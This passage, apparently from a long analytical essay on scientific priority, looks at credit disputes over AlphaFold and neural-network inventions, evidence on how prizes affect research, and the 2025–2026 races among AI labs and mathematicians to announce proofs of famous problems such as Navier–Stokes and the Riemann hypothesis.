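The talk discouraged some academics. Baker recalled "a fair amount of doom and gloom" in *Deep Mind's AI for Protein Structure Is Coming to the Masses*, a *Nature* news story reprinted by Portside. Minkyung Baek, a computational chemist in his group, said, "I felt like I lost my job at the time". But the talk also gave her ideas she couldn't wait to try. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a three-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) lists five advances that DeepMind had mentioned, such as having the network produce atomic coordinates directly. Without a published method to follow, the team tried many ways of combining these ideas. Their best version passed information back and forth between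 the protein's sequence, a map of distances and a three-dimensional model. It clearly beat every CASP entry they compared it with except AlphaFold 2.

RoseTTAFold could not have sped up the discovery, because AlphaFold 2 already worked and RoseTTAFold grew out of DeepMind's talk. It probably did not prompt DeepMind to write its paper either, because *Nature* received the paper four days before the public tests of RoseTTAFold began. DeepMind may, however, have heard about the project privately.

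Competition may have sped up publication, but probably by weeks rather than months. *Nature* accepted the paper in 62 days and published it three days later, on the same day the competing paper came out. That is fast, but an editor would have wanted to publish such an important paper quickly anyway.

DeepMind's release of its code is harder to judge. The company had promised in December to make the software available, but had not said in what form. Fortune (2021) reported that DeepMind had talked of an interface through which researchers could request predictions, which would have let it keep the code private. On 18 June, a few days after Baker's group posted its preprint, Hassabis wrote on Twitter that DeepMind's paper was under review and would come with open-source code. The timing suggests that the rival preprint influenced at least the announcement. By then DeepMind had much less to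 gain by withholding the code, since biologists could soon use something nearly as good.

DeepMind had less reason to publish in the winter because CASP had already established its priority. The contest gave the company a public date and an independent score without requiring it to reveal the whole method. The delay also had some benefits, as the version DeepMind released was about 16 times faster than the one it had used in the contest.

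DeepMind was slower to share AlphaFold 3 than its predecessor. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reported an outcry when AlphaFold 3 appeared in *Nature* in May 2024 with limited access. Researchers could use it only through a server that prevented them from testing potential drugs. According to Human Progress, DeepMind said this balanced access for research against commercial interests. Its sister company Isomorphic Labs was using the system to develop drugs. DeepMind released the code for academic use in November 2024, a month after the Nobel Prize, but it had promised in May to do so within six months. Critics and rival copies probably influenced the release more than the prize did. DeepMind had wanted credit for both systems, so it probably released them differently because more profit was at stake in the second.

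### Schmidhuber's priority claims

The loudest critic of the physics prize was Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who has long argued that the best-known neural network researchers took credit for other people's inventions. He has a stake in the dispute because he did not share the field's biggest prizes, although he and Sepp Hochreiter published long short-term memory, a network widely used for speech and text, in 1997.

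His best-documented claim concerns backpropagation, the method that tells a network how to change each weight to reduce its error. Suppose a small network turns an input x into a prediction y = w₂·f(w₁x), where f is a fixed function, and the correct answer is t. The error is D = (y − t)². The chain rule of calculus gives

∂D/∂w₂ = 2(y − t)·f(w₁x)

∂D/∂w₁ = 2(y − t)·w₂·f′(w₁x)·x

Both lines contain 2(y − t), so a computer can calculate it once and work backwards from the output, reusing each result for the layer before. This makes it practical to train a network with millions of weights. Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) traces the efficient general method to a 1970 master's thesis by the Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa, which did not mention neural networks. The American researcher Paul Werbos later applied the method to neural networks. David Rumelhart, Hinton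 and Ronald Williams published their famous paper on it in 1986.

In 2020 Schmidhuber attacked the Honda Prize, a Japanese engineering award, for crediting Hinton with inventing backpropagation. Synced (2020) reports that his 6,300-word critique listed six "false and/or misleading attributions". Hinton replied on Reddit that he had never claimed to have invented it, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Geoff Hinton Agrees That He Didn't Invent Backpropagation*. He said Rumelhart had reinvented it without knowing the history, and that his own contribution was to show clearly that it could make networks learn useful internal features. He also said debating Schmidhuber in public only encouraged him.

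Schmidhuber's claim about generative adversarial networks, or GANs, is weaker. In a GAN, one network makes fake data, such as photographs, and a second tries to distinguish it from real data, so each improves by competing with the other. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, published the idea in 2014. In 1990 Schmidhuber had described two networks that also compete. The first produces outputs that affect its surroundings, the second predicts those effects, and the first is rewarded when the second is wrong. He argues that a GAN is the special case in which the effect to predict is whether an output counts as real.

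When Schmidhuber raised the issue at a leading AI conference in 2016, most of the field sided with Goodfellow, according to Analytics India Magazine. Schmidhuber replied that "the part of the community that counts" had not, and cited his own peer-reviewed paper. Goodfellow's paper had already compared GANs with another of Schmidhuber's methods. It argued that competition was the entire training goal in a GAN but only supplemented a different goal in the older method.

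Schmidhuber has also published a point-by-point critique of the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, which Bengio, Hinton and Yann LeCun shared. He introduces it in a post, *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning*, where he writes that science should resolve controversies through facts. But a list of earlier inventions can't refute every reason given for the award. In its announcement, reproduced in DFKI's *Fathers of the Deep Learning Revolution Receive ACM A.M. Turing Award*, ACM also praised the three for staying committed to neural networks in the early 2000s, when few others did.

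Schmidhuber (2025), in the online thread *IAIFI Research Panel*, called Hopfield and Hinton's Nobel Prize a prize "for plagiarism". He wrote that they had republished methods developed by Amari and by the Ukrainian researcher Alexey Ivakhnenko, who was training networks with several layers in the 1960s.

### Amari, Werbos and the Academy's answer

The case for Amari is strong. In 1972, ten years before Hopfield, he published a network of threshold units that could learn and recall patterns. The Academy's scientific background cites Amari's paper as one of six on recurrent networks inspired by magnets, but his name appears only in the reference list. Hopfield's supporters can point to his energy formula, which made the network's behaviour easier to understand and let physicists apply their own methods to it.

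In *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes*, Stephen Grossberg, another pioneer of neural networks, disputed both laureates' priority. He named Amari, Werbos and David Parker among those who had developed backpropagation before Hinton. He also wrote that building up a research department had left him without the "time or strength to fight for priority" for his own models.

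Fortune (2024) reported the complaint that the Academy had overlooked Werbos and Amari. The complaint about Werbos assumes that Hinton won for backpropagation, but the press release credits him with the Boltzmann machine and doesn't mention backpropagation. The longer scientific background says that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams "reinvented" backpropagation, and cites Linnainmaa and Werbos. It gives more weight to the three's demonstration that a network with a hidden layer could learn tasks impossible without one.

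The Boltzmann machine connects neural networks to physics, but it contributed much less to today's AI than backpropagation did. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, wrote that it was still not entirely clear what Hinton had won for. He also quoted Steve Hanson, a long-time defender of Hinton, who agreed that the committee did not know the field's history very well. Hinton told *The New York Times* that his work would better suit a Nobel Prize in computer science, if there were one. The statutes keep nominations and deliberations secret for 50 years, so researchers cannot find out until at least 2074 whether the Academy considered Amari.

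Much of the argument continues because the two sides answer different questions.

| Dispute | What the record establishes | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Linnainmaa described the method in 1970, and Hinton accepts that he was not first | How much credit is due for showing what it could do |
| Memory networks | Amari published in 1972 and Hopfield in 1982 | How much Hopfield's energy formula added |
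| GANs | Schmidhuber described two competing networks in 1990, and Goodfellow published in 2014 | Whether a special case of a broad idea is a new invention |

In a blog post, the machine-learning researcher Dettmers (2017) argues that having an idea, communicating it and making it work matter equally. Schmidhuber gives much more weight to having the idea, but he also makes a reasonable demand that doesn't depend on how the three are weighted. In his *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, he says that people who reinvent something must say so once they learn of the earlier work. Others can check their later papers to see whether they did.

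An earlier paper doesn't prove that later researchers plagiarized it, since Merton found independent rediscovery throughout the history of science. Schmidhuber answers that failing to credit the originators in later surveys makes any plagiarism deliberate. Such an omission can be unfair, but it doesn't show whether the later researchers took the idea from the earlier work.

Schmidhuber's campaign resembles the priority disputes in which Merton thought bystanders were defending the norm that discoverers should get credit. Schmidhuber gains nothing directly when Amari or Linnainmaa gets more credit, although he may gain indirectly if Hinton gets less. Most of the arguing took place decades after the work, so it reveals little about how competition for priority affects the pace of research.

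The history of backpropagation suggests one way that credit could affect the pace of research. Linnainmaa had the general method in 1970, but it became popular among neural-network researchers only after 1986. Knowing about it sooner might have saved them years, though they would still have had slow computers and little data. A strict priority rule gives researchers little credit for explaining and testing someone else's neglected idea. Giving some credit to those who make an idea useful may get good ideas into use faster, but it is unfair to the inventor if the inventor goes unnamed.

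### Whether prizes change the pace of research

A prize could speed up research by making people work harder to win it and, once awarded, by drawing others to the winning topic. Economists have better evidence about the second effect.

*Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) studied more than 11,000 topics in 19 disciplines. It matched each prizewinning topic with similar topics in the same field that had grown in the same way but had not won. In the five to ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics produced 40% more papers than their matches and attracted 37% more new researchers. Funding did not seem to explain the difference.

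The matching makes it less likely that prizes went to topics that were already growing faster. Committees may still have noticed signs of promise that did not show up in earlier publication counts, such as a new instrument that was about to become cheap. More papers also do not necessarily mean earlier discoveries, and the new researchers may have moved from other topics.

Growth was greater when the prize was specific to one discipline and rewarded recent work. On that basis, the chemistry prize should have had more effect than the physics prize, because it honoured a system published three years earlier, while the physics prize mainly honoured work from the 1980s that most people regard as computer science.

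Winning a prize can also change a researcher's later work. In *Prizes and Productivity*, Borjas and Doran (2015) compared winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, with contenders who had won other major prizes but not this one. The medal goes only to people aged 40 or under. The two groups published at similar rates until the award, and then the medallists' output fell behind. About half of the decline came from medallists moving into unfamiliar subjects, where they took longer to produce papers.

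Because of the age limit, contenders who pass 40 can no longer win the medal either, so losing the chance to win can't explain why only the medallists slowed down. The medallists may have worked less because they had already won so much recognition, or they may have felt free to try harder problems. The first explanation would support the view that a desire for prestige drives effort, while the second suggests that the medallists had been waiting for job security and fame before following their curiosity. The study covers only a few dozen medallists, and because it counts papers, it could miss the value of a risky project that succeeds 20 years later. It also can't show how much harder all the contenders worked while they could still win.

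The best evidence on whether prizes encourage invention comes from farming. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) studied a century of competitions for better farm machinery run by the Royal Agricultural Society of England. The society announced the eligible types of machine in advance, often on a fixed rotation, so it was not simply choosing whatever was already popular. Prizes drew more entrants and raised the quality of patents in those categories, and medals had more effect than money. This suggests that prestige sped up invention, although some of the medals' appeal was commercial, since manufacturers could advertise them to sell more ploughs.

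The Nobel Prize is a much weaker incentive than these competitions because nobody announces its topics in advance, and winners often wait decades. Hassabis and Jumper waited only about four years after the CASP result. If other lab leaders now expect a similarly short wait, the prize may influence their choice of projects more than it used to, especially by drawing them to famous problems in biology, chemistry and physics.

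### AI after October 2024

The prizes had no obvious effect on AI spending. OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion on 2 October 2024, six days before the physics announcement, and the large technology companies had been spending more on data centres all year. Investors were also already funding the prizewinning work in chemistry. Xaira Therapeutics, a drug company that Baker co-founded, had started in April 2024 with more than $1 billion. The prize may have helped Isomorphic Labs raise $600 million in March 2025, but the company had signed large agreements with drug makers over a year earlier.

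The prizes did not make Google DeepMind more open in general. By April 2025 it had an embargo on some generative AI papers, even though an openly published paper had won its chief executive a Nobel Prize. The company may have seen little conflict, since it could publish scientific results that might win prizes while withholding how it built its commercial language models. If so, a desire for Nobel Prizes might speed up AI for biology without affecting the development of chatbots.

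A test like the one by Jin and colleagues would need several more years of data. Even then, matching topics would be hard to find, because few other fields were growing the way AI was in 2024.

In February 2025 the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering went to seven people for modern machine learning, including Hinton, Hopfield, Bengio, LeCun and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. Because it can go to more people than a Nobel Prize, it could include some who would have had to compete for a Nobel share, but a prize shared by seven probably brings each of them less prestige. In March the Turing Award went to Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton for their work on reinforcement learning, much of which dated from the 1980s. None of the 2025 Nobel Prizes in the sciences was for work on AI.

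Heads of AI companies seldom say publicly that they want prizes. Hassabis called the Nobel "the honour of a lifetime" after winning it, and in the same statement said he had devoted his career to AI because it could improve billions of lives. Both remarks can be sincere, and neither shows that he worked faster in the hope of winning. That month, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used the Nobel Prize as a benchmark for machines in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he described a future AI system that would be smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. The comparison is not evidence of whether he would like a prize himself.

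## Races to announce results first in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies raced to announce solutions to famous mathematical problems before each other and sometimes before university mathematicians. A lab that solves such a problem can win worldwide attention the same day, whereas a scientist may wait decades for a Nobel Prize. Mathematicians broadly agree on which problems are famous, and a correct proof settles a problem for good, so it is usually clear who has won. To judge what the racing achieved, it helps to ask in each case what triggered the effort, how much money was at stake, what came sooner and what the hurry made worse.

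### An Olympiad and a list of old problems

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. The score was just enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. The contest's markers had graded DeepMind's answers, while three former medallists had graded OpenAI's. People involved in the contest objected to OpenAI's timing, saying the organisers had asked AI companies to wait until a week after the closing ceremony so that the students could enjoy their success. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that an organiser had asked the company to wait only until the ceremony was over, and that it had done so.

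Neither company stood to win prize money. Both models had already solved the problems, so rushing the announcement could bring the news forward by about a week but couldn't improve the models. The rush also did little harm, since OpenAI published its answers and anyone could check them. The contest's fixed date may have sped up preparation, because a lab that isn't ready in July has to wait a year. But it would have done so even if the labs had agreed to announce their scores together.

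A hasty announcement did more damage three months later. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. On 17 October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice-president of OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom pointed out that he lists a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had only found solutions that other people had already published. Weil deleted his post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had made a similar claim, apologised for the misunderstanding, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing.

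The search was useful, because mathematicians often don't know that an obscure paper has already answered their question. But the hurry led only to a false announcement, which a short message to Bloom would have prevented. No particular rival seems to have been close, so a general eagerness to announce probably explains the mistake better than fear of losing a race.

By the summer of 2026, AI companies often attached a formal proof to their announcements, written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains, people still have to confirm that the theorem in the code means the same as the one in the announcement. Lean makes a premature claim much less likely to be false. Later disputes were mostly about the readability of proofs and credit for earlier work,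 which Lean doesn't address.

### What the Navier–Stokes problem asks

The most bitter dispute concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (internal friction) and f an outside force, such as the push of a propeller. The second line means the fluid can't be compressed. Setting ν to zero gives the simpler Euler equations. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

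A mathematician can win the prize by proving either that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth (statements A and B in the official description) or that some smooth force makes a smooth flow break down (statements C and D).

It may seem easy to make a flow blow up if one can choose the force. One could pick any velocity that grows without limit and let the force be whatever balances the equation:

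f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu

But the terms on the right also grow without limit, and f normally grows with them. The hard part is finding a flow in which these terms cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, developed a way to approach this version of the problem while most of their colleagues relied on computer simulations. They added up infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved flow on its own. The combined flow blew up, but adding so many layers also made the force rough. By 2023 they had a result of this kind for the Euler equations, but they still had to make the force smooth.

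### From a rumour to a proof in 88 hours

Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on this remaining step in what they called a personal collaboration. They used AI models from several companies, including OpenAI's coding tool Codex. After most of a year of slow progress, they had a breakthrough in August 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
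|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge find a blowup of the Euler equations with a smooth force |
| 22 August | They finish checking it in Lean |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour that someone has solved two Millennium problems, and sets its model to work on the open ones |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents find a proof for Navier–Stokes |
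| 6 September | OpenAI finishes the Lean check and contacts the pair |
| 7 September, just before midnight | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish three results, including the one on Euler |
| 8 September, morning | OpenAI publishes its Navier–Stokes proof |

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company ran many copies of the model as agents, which could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Some groups tried to prove statements A and B, while others tried C and D. OpenAI also gave the agents easier problems, and nearly 100 agents showed in about 50 hours that the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. The company then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others.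 The successful group, which had about 10,000 agents working at once, proved statements C and D about 88 hours after the first agents had started. The Lean check took another 17 hours.

*OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars" on a call with reporters. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), the developer Simon Willison roughly estimated that the 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) the agents wrote across all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, and that the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would have cost $6.5 million. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the $1 million prize.

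The rumour could have prompted OpenAI to act because a rival seemed to be ahead, or because AI now seemed able to solve such problems. Suppose a lab values a proof at $50 million and an attempt costs $5 million. If the lab thinks it has a 5% chance of success, an attempt has an expected value of only $2.5 million, so it shouldn't try. If a rumour raises its estimate to 30%, the expected value becomes $15 million and the attempt is worthwhile, even if the lab cares no more about winning than before. News of the transistor could have had the same effect on Bell Laboratories' competitors. Willison asks whether news of an unpublished solution might now be enough to make someone spend millions of dollars trying to get there first.

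Sam Altman's explanation fits both effects. He wrote that rumours had credited Anthropic's models with solving a Millennium problem and "we were curious if ours could do it too". He was curious about how his company's model compared with a competitor's, since someone curious only about fluids could have waited for the rival's paper.

### The dispute over authorship and data

OpenAI's account and Buckmaster's differ mainly over what happened in private calls on 6 September. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* gives both versions. In his first message to Alpöge, Bubeck said that an internal model had proved Navier–Stokes "with very little human input", and offered the pair all the academic honours. Because of the rumour, OpenAI believed the pair had solved the same problem. Bubeck says he learned only on the call that they had solved Euler instead.

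Buckmaster alleged that Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship. Bubeck replied that he had "never ever" asked to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work. He said they had been discussing whether Buckmaster might be lead author of a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and that he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. The two men may be describing the same proposal. According to Willison's summary of Buckmaster's complaint, OpenAI offered to let Buckmaster write a paper about its result but made clear it would not invite Alpöge.

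When Buckmaster said he would make the conversation public, Bubeck asked why he would ruin his career. Buckmaster took this as a threat. Bubeck says that he was responding to a threat to take unfounded accusations to the press, and that he withdrew the remark during the call. He later apologised for an "extremely poor choice of words". Altman said that Bubeck and the rest of the team had acted with integrity. No independent party has examined the messages or established what the two men said on the calls.

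Buckmaster also disputed the claim of very little human input, because he learned during the calls that a whole team had worked on the problem. By OpenAI's own account, people chose which problems to try, moved agents between them and arranged the exchange of ideas. Bubeck says nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they couldn't have contributed much to the mathematics. Both descriptions can be accurate, since managing a large search takes work even if the managers can't do the mathematics.

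A more serious question is whether the pair's drafts, which they had put into Codex throughout the project, helped OpenAI to beat them. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that the next day the company went further and called it "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system. That period covers the breakthrough in August, but the project had begun many months earlier.

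Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, but its Euler proof used a completely different one. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) traced OpenAI's strategy to published papers by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, which OpenAI cites. The agents could have found the approach in those papers, so the similarity between the Navier–Stokes proofs is weak evidence that they learned it from private drafts.

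OpenAI accepts that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to the result for the Euler equations with an outside force, and claims the Navier–Stokes result for itself. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Martínez-Zoroa said that it would have been nice to finish the work themselves but that he was very happy for Buckmaster. He and Córdoba had published their partial results, which let two better-equipped teams race for the last and most famous step. In the models of Boyer and Heesen, scientists hide partial results when the last step brings far more credit than the earlier ones. After September, other mathematicians may reasonably decide to publish less of their unfinished work, or to keep it out of AI tools.

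### What the Navier–Stokes race sped up

The rumour led OpenAI to try a model it already had on a particular set of famous problems. It did not cause OpenAI to build the model, because training had begun four days earlier. OpenAI also gave a sudden improvement in the model's performance as a reason for the attempt. The company would surely have tried the model on hard mathematics soon anyway, since it had already published ten AI results in August. If it would otherwise have attempted Navier–Stokes two months later, the race brought the theorem forward by two months but did not speed up the development of the underlying capability.

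Quanta Magazine reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge had an unverified proof of blowup for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes. They might have solved the full problem themselves by the end of the year, although the last step in such work can take much longer than expected.

The pair had meant to keep working on a more elegant account, but released their papers early because they heard that word of their progress had reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised for the Euler paper, which he said "can only be described as AI slop". He would have preferred to spend weeks making the proofs readable.

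Haste made structures less accurate in Hill and Stein's protein races, but it didn't make the Euler result less reliable, because a computer had already checked it. The hurry instead left mathematicians with correct theorems that few people could follow, and they had to spend time understanding work that its discoverers had been about to explain.

### Hundreds of papers and one withheld proof

OpenAI released far more mathematics in October, publishing hundreds of papers on 6 October and announcing three major results on 26 October, all under the name "OpenAI". According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the company has named no human authors on its results since May. A spokesperson said one such paper was "the result of work from everyone at OpenAI". Anthropic names its model Claude as the author of some papers, while Google DeepMind still lists its researchers.

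This practice gives OpenAI's mathematicians less reason to race for personal credit, since a paper credited to the whole company adds little to one person's reputation. If OpenAI needed to offer its researchers scientific credit to keep them working, it would probably name them on the papers. It seems either to care more about its own reputation or to expect its staff to earn recognition in other ways.

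One of the three results of 26 October was a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the physics of the strong nuclear force, exists as exact mathematics. This is half of another Millennium problem. The other two were a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how waves spread, and a disproof of a widely held assumption about how quickly computers can solve certain hard problems. 字母榜's *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave each result to a group of outside experts, who were to check and explain the proof, examine whether it credited earlier work, and decide how to release it.

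Mathematicians could therefore read about the Yang–Mills proof but not the proof itself. Lausson (2026) reported in *« Aucune raison scientifique de retarder » la preuve* that nine of them called on OpenAI to publish it without delay. *1 147 pages d'une complexité « redoutable »* (Lausson, 2026) reported that the five physicists on the committee refused to release the 1,147 pages before checking them. They released the Lean proof on 10 November, 15 days after the announcement.

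The wait proved useful because Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) found two problems. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, a statement from later that month, they wrote that the theorem OpenAI had first offered as a test was "a bit too weak" to establish that it had constructed Yang–Mills theory. They devised stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. Lean would not have caught either problem, because it checks whether a proof is valid, not whether it proves the advertised theorem or credits earlier work.

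OpenAI's announcement resembled the sealed envelope that Georges Bouligand lodged with the French Academy during his race with Norbert Wiener. The company publicly dated its claim but kept the proof private. Labs could use this method to establish priority without rushing a paper, but competitors would also learn that the goal can be reached. The committee accepted that the community, rather than a group like itself, should decide how long to hold such proofs. On 25 November, it released the rest of OpenAI's material, labelled as unchecked.

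The October results show that a two-week delay does little harm if nobody can take the credit in the meantime. Physicists had waited since the 1950s for a proof about Yang–Mills theory, and probably few of them needed it urgently in early November. The delay mattered most to people who wanted to check the claim, build on it or prove the other half themselves.

### Two claims about the Riemann hypothesis

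On 20 November 2026, the day that a stronger result on Navier–Stokes also appeared, two mathematicians put forward proofs of the Riemann hypothesis within hours of each other. It dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only at points whose real part is 1/2. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that, if this is true, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

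Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the hypothesis and a generalisation to a wider family of functions. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no paper. The work took less than six weeks, according to 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026), so it began at least three days after OpenAI released hundreds of papers in early October. Alpöge may have been responding to a competitor, but the dates alone don't prove it.

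Other mathematicians confirmed the proof within a day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that all four of his checks finished without errors on 21 November, including one with a separately written checking program. But the proof was hard to understand. One expert told Quanta Magazine that the note read "like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. Rubinstein used three AI models to help write a guide to the argument. By 22 November the guide was 265 pages long and still did not prove the central inequality in ordinary mathematical terms.

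On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Waiting five days would have given readers a much more manageable proof. It would also have meant losing priority if someone else had published in that time, and another claim was ready to appear.

Alessandro Masullo had worked for 12 years, without using AI, on a proof of an even more general version. The Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad had been studying the manuscript for months. Both knew that it had gaps, and they planned to spend another year correcting it and consulting experts. A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, put the 940-page manuscript online. APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026) reports that Vakil posted it during a meeting of the society's leadership and used the word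 "hurried" in his notice.

Within eight hours, readers using AI had found errors. Vakil said Masullo would have to resolve the problems before mathematicians could accept the proof (IANS, 2026). The race can't have shortened the 12 years of work, but it brought the draft out a year early, with known gaps in the proof of a famous claim. Publication did help by exposing errors in hours that private readers could have taken much longer to find, although Masullo may already have known about some of them.

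No company's profit depended on Masullo's manuscript, so this is the clearest case of academics hurrying because of priority. Alpöge had come first, but Masullo could still show that he had reached his ideas independently. If he had waited a year, sceptical readers might have suspected him of borrowing from the AI proof. Vakil and Conrad may also have wanted to show what people could do without AI. That motive would be closer to loyalty than to personal ambition, like that of the astronomers who fought for their countrymen to get credit for discovering Neptune.

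### Priority, advertising or a warning to the public

The companies' motives are less clear than Masullo's. OpenAI said it published the Navier–Stokes result because it was important "to inform the world about the pace of AI progress" and about what to expect from its next models. Critics saw the announcement as advertising. In the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (June 2026), 16 scholars objected to companies using mathematics to promote their products and announcing results on "market timelines", before mathematicians could evaluate them.

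Michael Harris, a professor at Columbia University and one of the 16, put this more strongly, describing "a competition to the death" in which the main labs use mathematics to attract investment and survive (quoted in The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*, 2026). At the time, Anthropic and xAI's parent company were moving towards stock-market listings. In a later article, *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026), Harris added that the industry regards theorem proving as a step towards more general reasoning.

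If the industry is right about that, companies have a commercial reason to do mathematics apart from publicity. The Leiden Declaration explains that computers can check formal proofs, so a lab can generate vast numbers of problems and train its models on the results. Such training would be worth paying for even if the lab never told anyone which theorems its models had proved, so its value can't explain why a lab would hurry to announce a particular theorem.

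OpenAI's behaviour in September offers some evidence about which motive mattered most.

| What OpenAI did | Scientific priority | Advertising | Informing the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started after hearing that someone else had succeeded | Counts against, unless it hoped to publish first | Fits | Fits |
| Offered the academic credit to the pair | Counts against | Fits, since its model would still get attention | Fits |
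| Did not want an Anthropic employee as an author of its proof | Little bearing | Fits | Little bearing |
| Published within two days of the Lean check | Fits | Fits | Explains publication but not the hurry |
| Kept the model private | Little bearing | Little bearing | Counts against, since outsiders could not test it |

Spending millions of dollars to solve a problem again made sense for a company comparing its model with a competitor's, since a close second would still impress customers and investors, but it would have done little for a scientist who wanted only priority. Bubeck's offer of credit also suggests that priority was not the only motive. It is weaker evidence, because he made the offer after the proof was finished, when he believed that the pair had already solved the problem. After he learned that they hadn't, OpenAI claimed Navier–Stokes for itself.

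Advertising is the motive that best fits the table, but it would also have fitted many other sequences of events, because almost any public success is good advertising. OpenAI's staff could also have had mixed motives. Bubeck is a mathematician, and a part in solving a Millennium problem would mean a great deal to most people with his training. The executives who approved the computing budget may have cared more about how the result would look beside Anthropic's.

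A wish to inform the public explains what OpenAI disclosed better than it explains the timing. OpenAI reported how many agents it had used, how long they took and how many tokens they wrote, which helped outsiders judge how capable such systems had become. The public also learns more from a result on a famous problem than from a test score. But people could have learned the same things a week later, after the pair had finished their paper. The European Mathematical Society celebrated the result, but said it was a major problem for open science that mathematicians in general could not use the model.

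The companies' desire to look good may affect the pace of research more than the scientists' desire for credit, because companies control the chips. Buckmaster and Alpöge could work around the clock to go faster, but OpenAI could move 10,000 agents to a new problem.

### How mathematicians responded

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Terence Tao (2026) linked to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", a declaration he had written with 24 other Fields Medal winners. They argued that solving problems is only a means to understanding, and that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. By 16 September the declaration had more than 7,200 signatures. Howlett, in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, notes that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. Tao now wrote that companies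 were increasingly focused on a race to build very powerful AI systems "regardless of their actual value to society".

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics faced a crisis but refused to sign. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) argued that mathematicians differ in what they want. Some seek understanding mainly to solve problems, while others solve problems mainly to understand. He thought the declaration implied that the second attitude was the right one, and he did not want to tell many of his colleagues, or himself, that their temperament was wrong. He disclosed that OpenAI had given him early access to some models but had never paid him.

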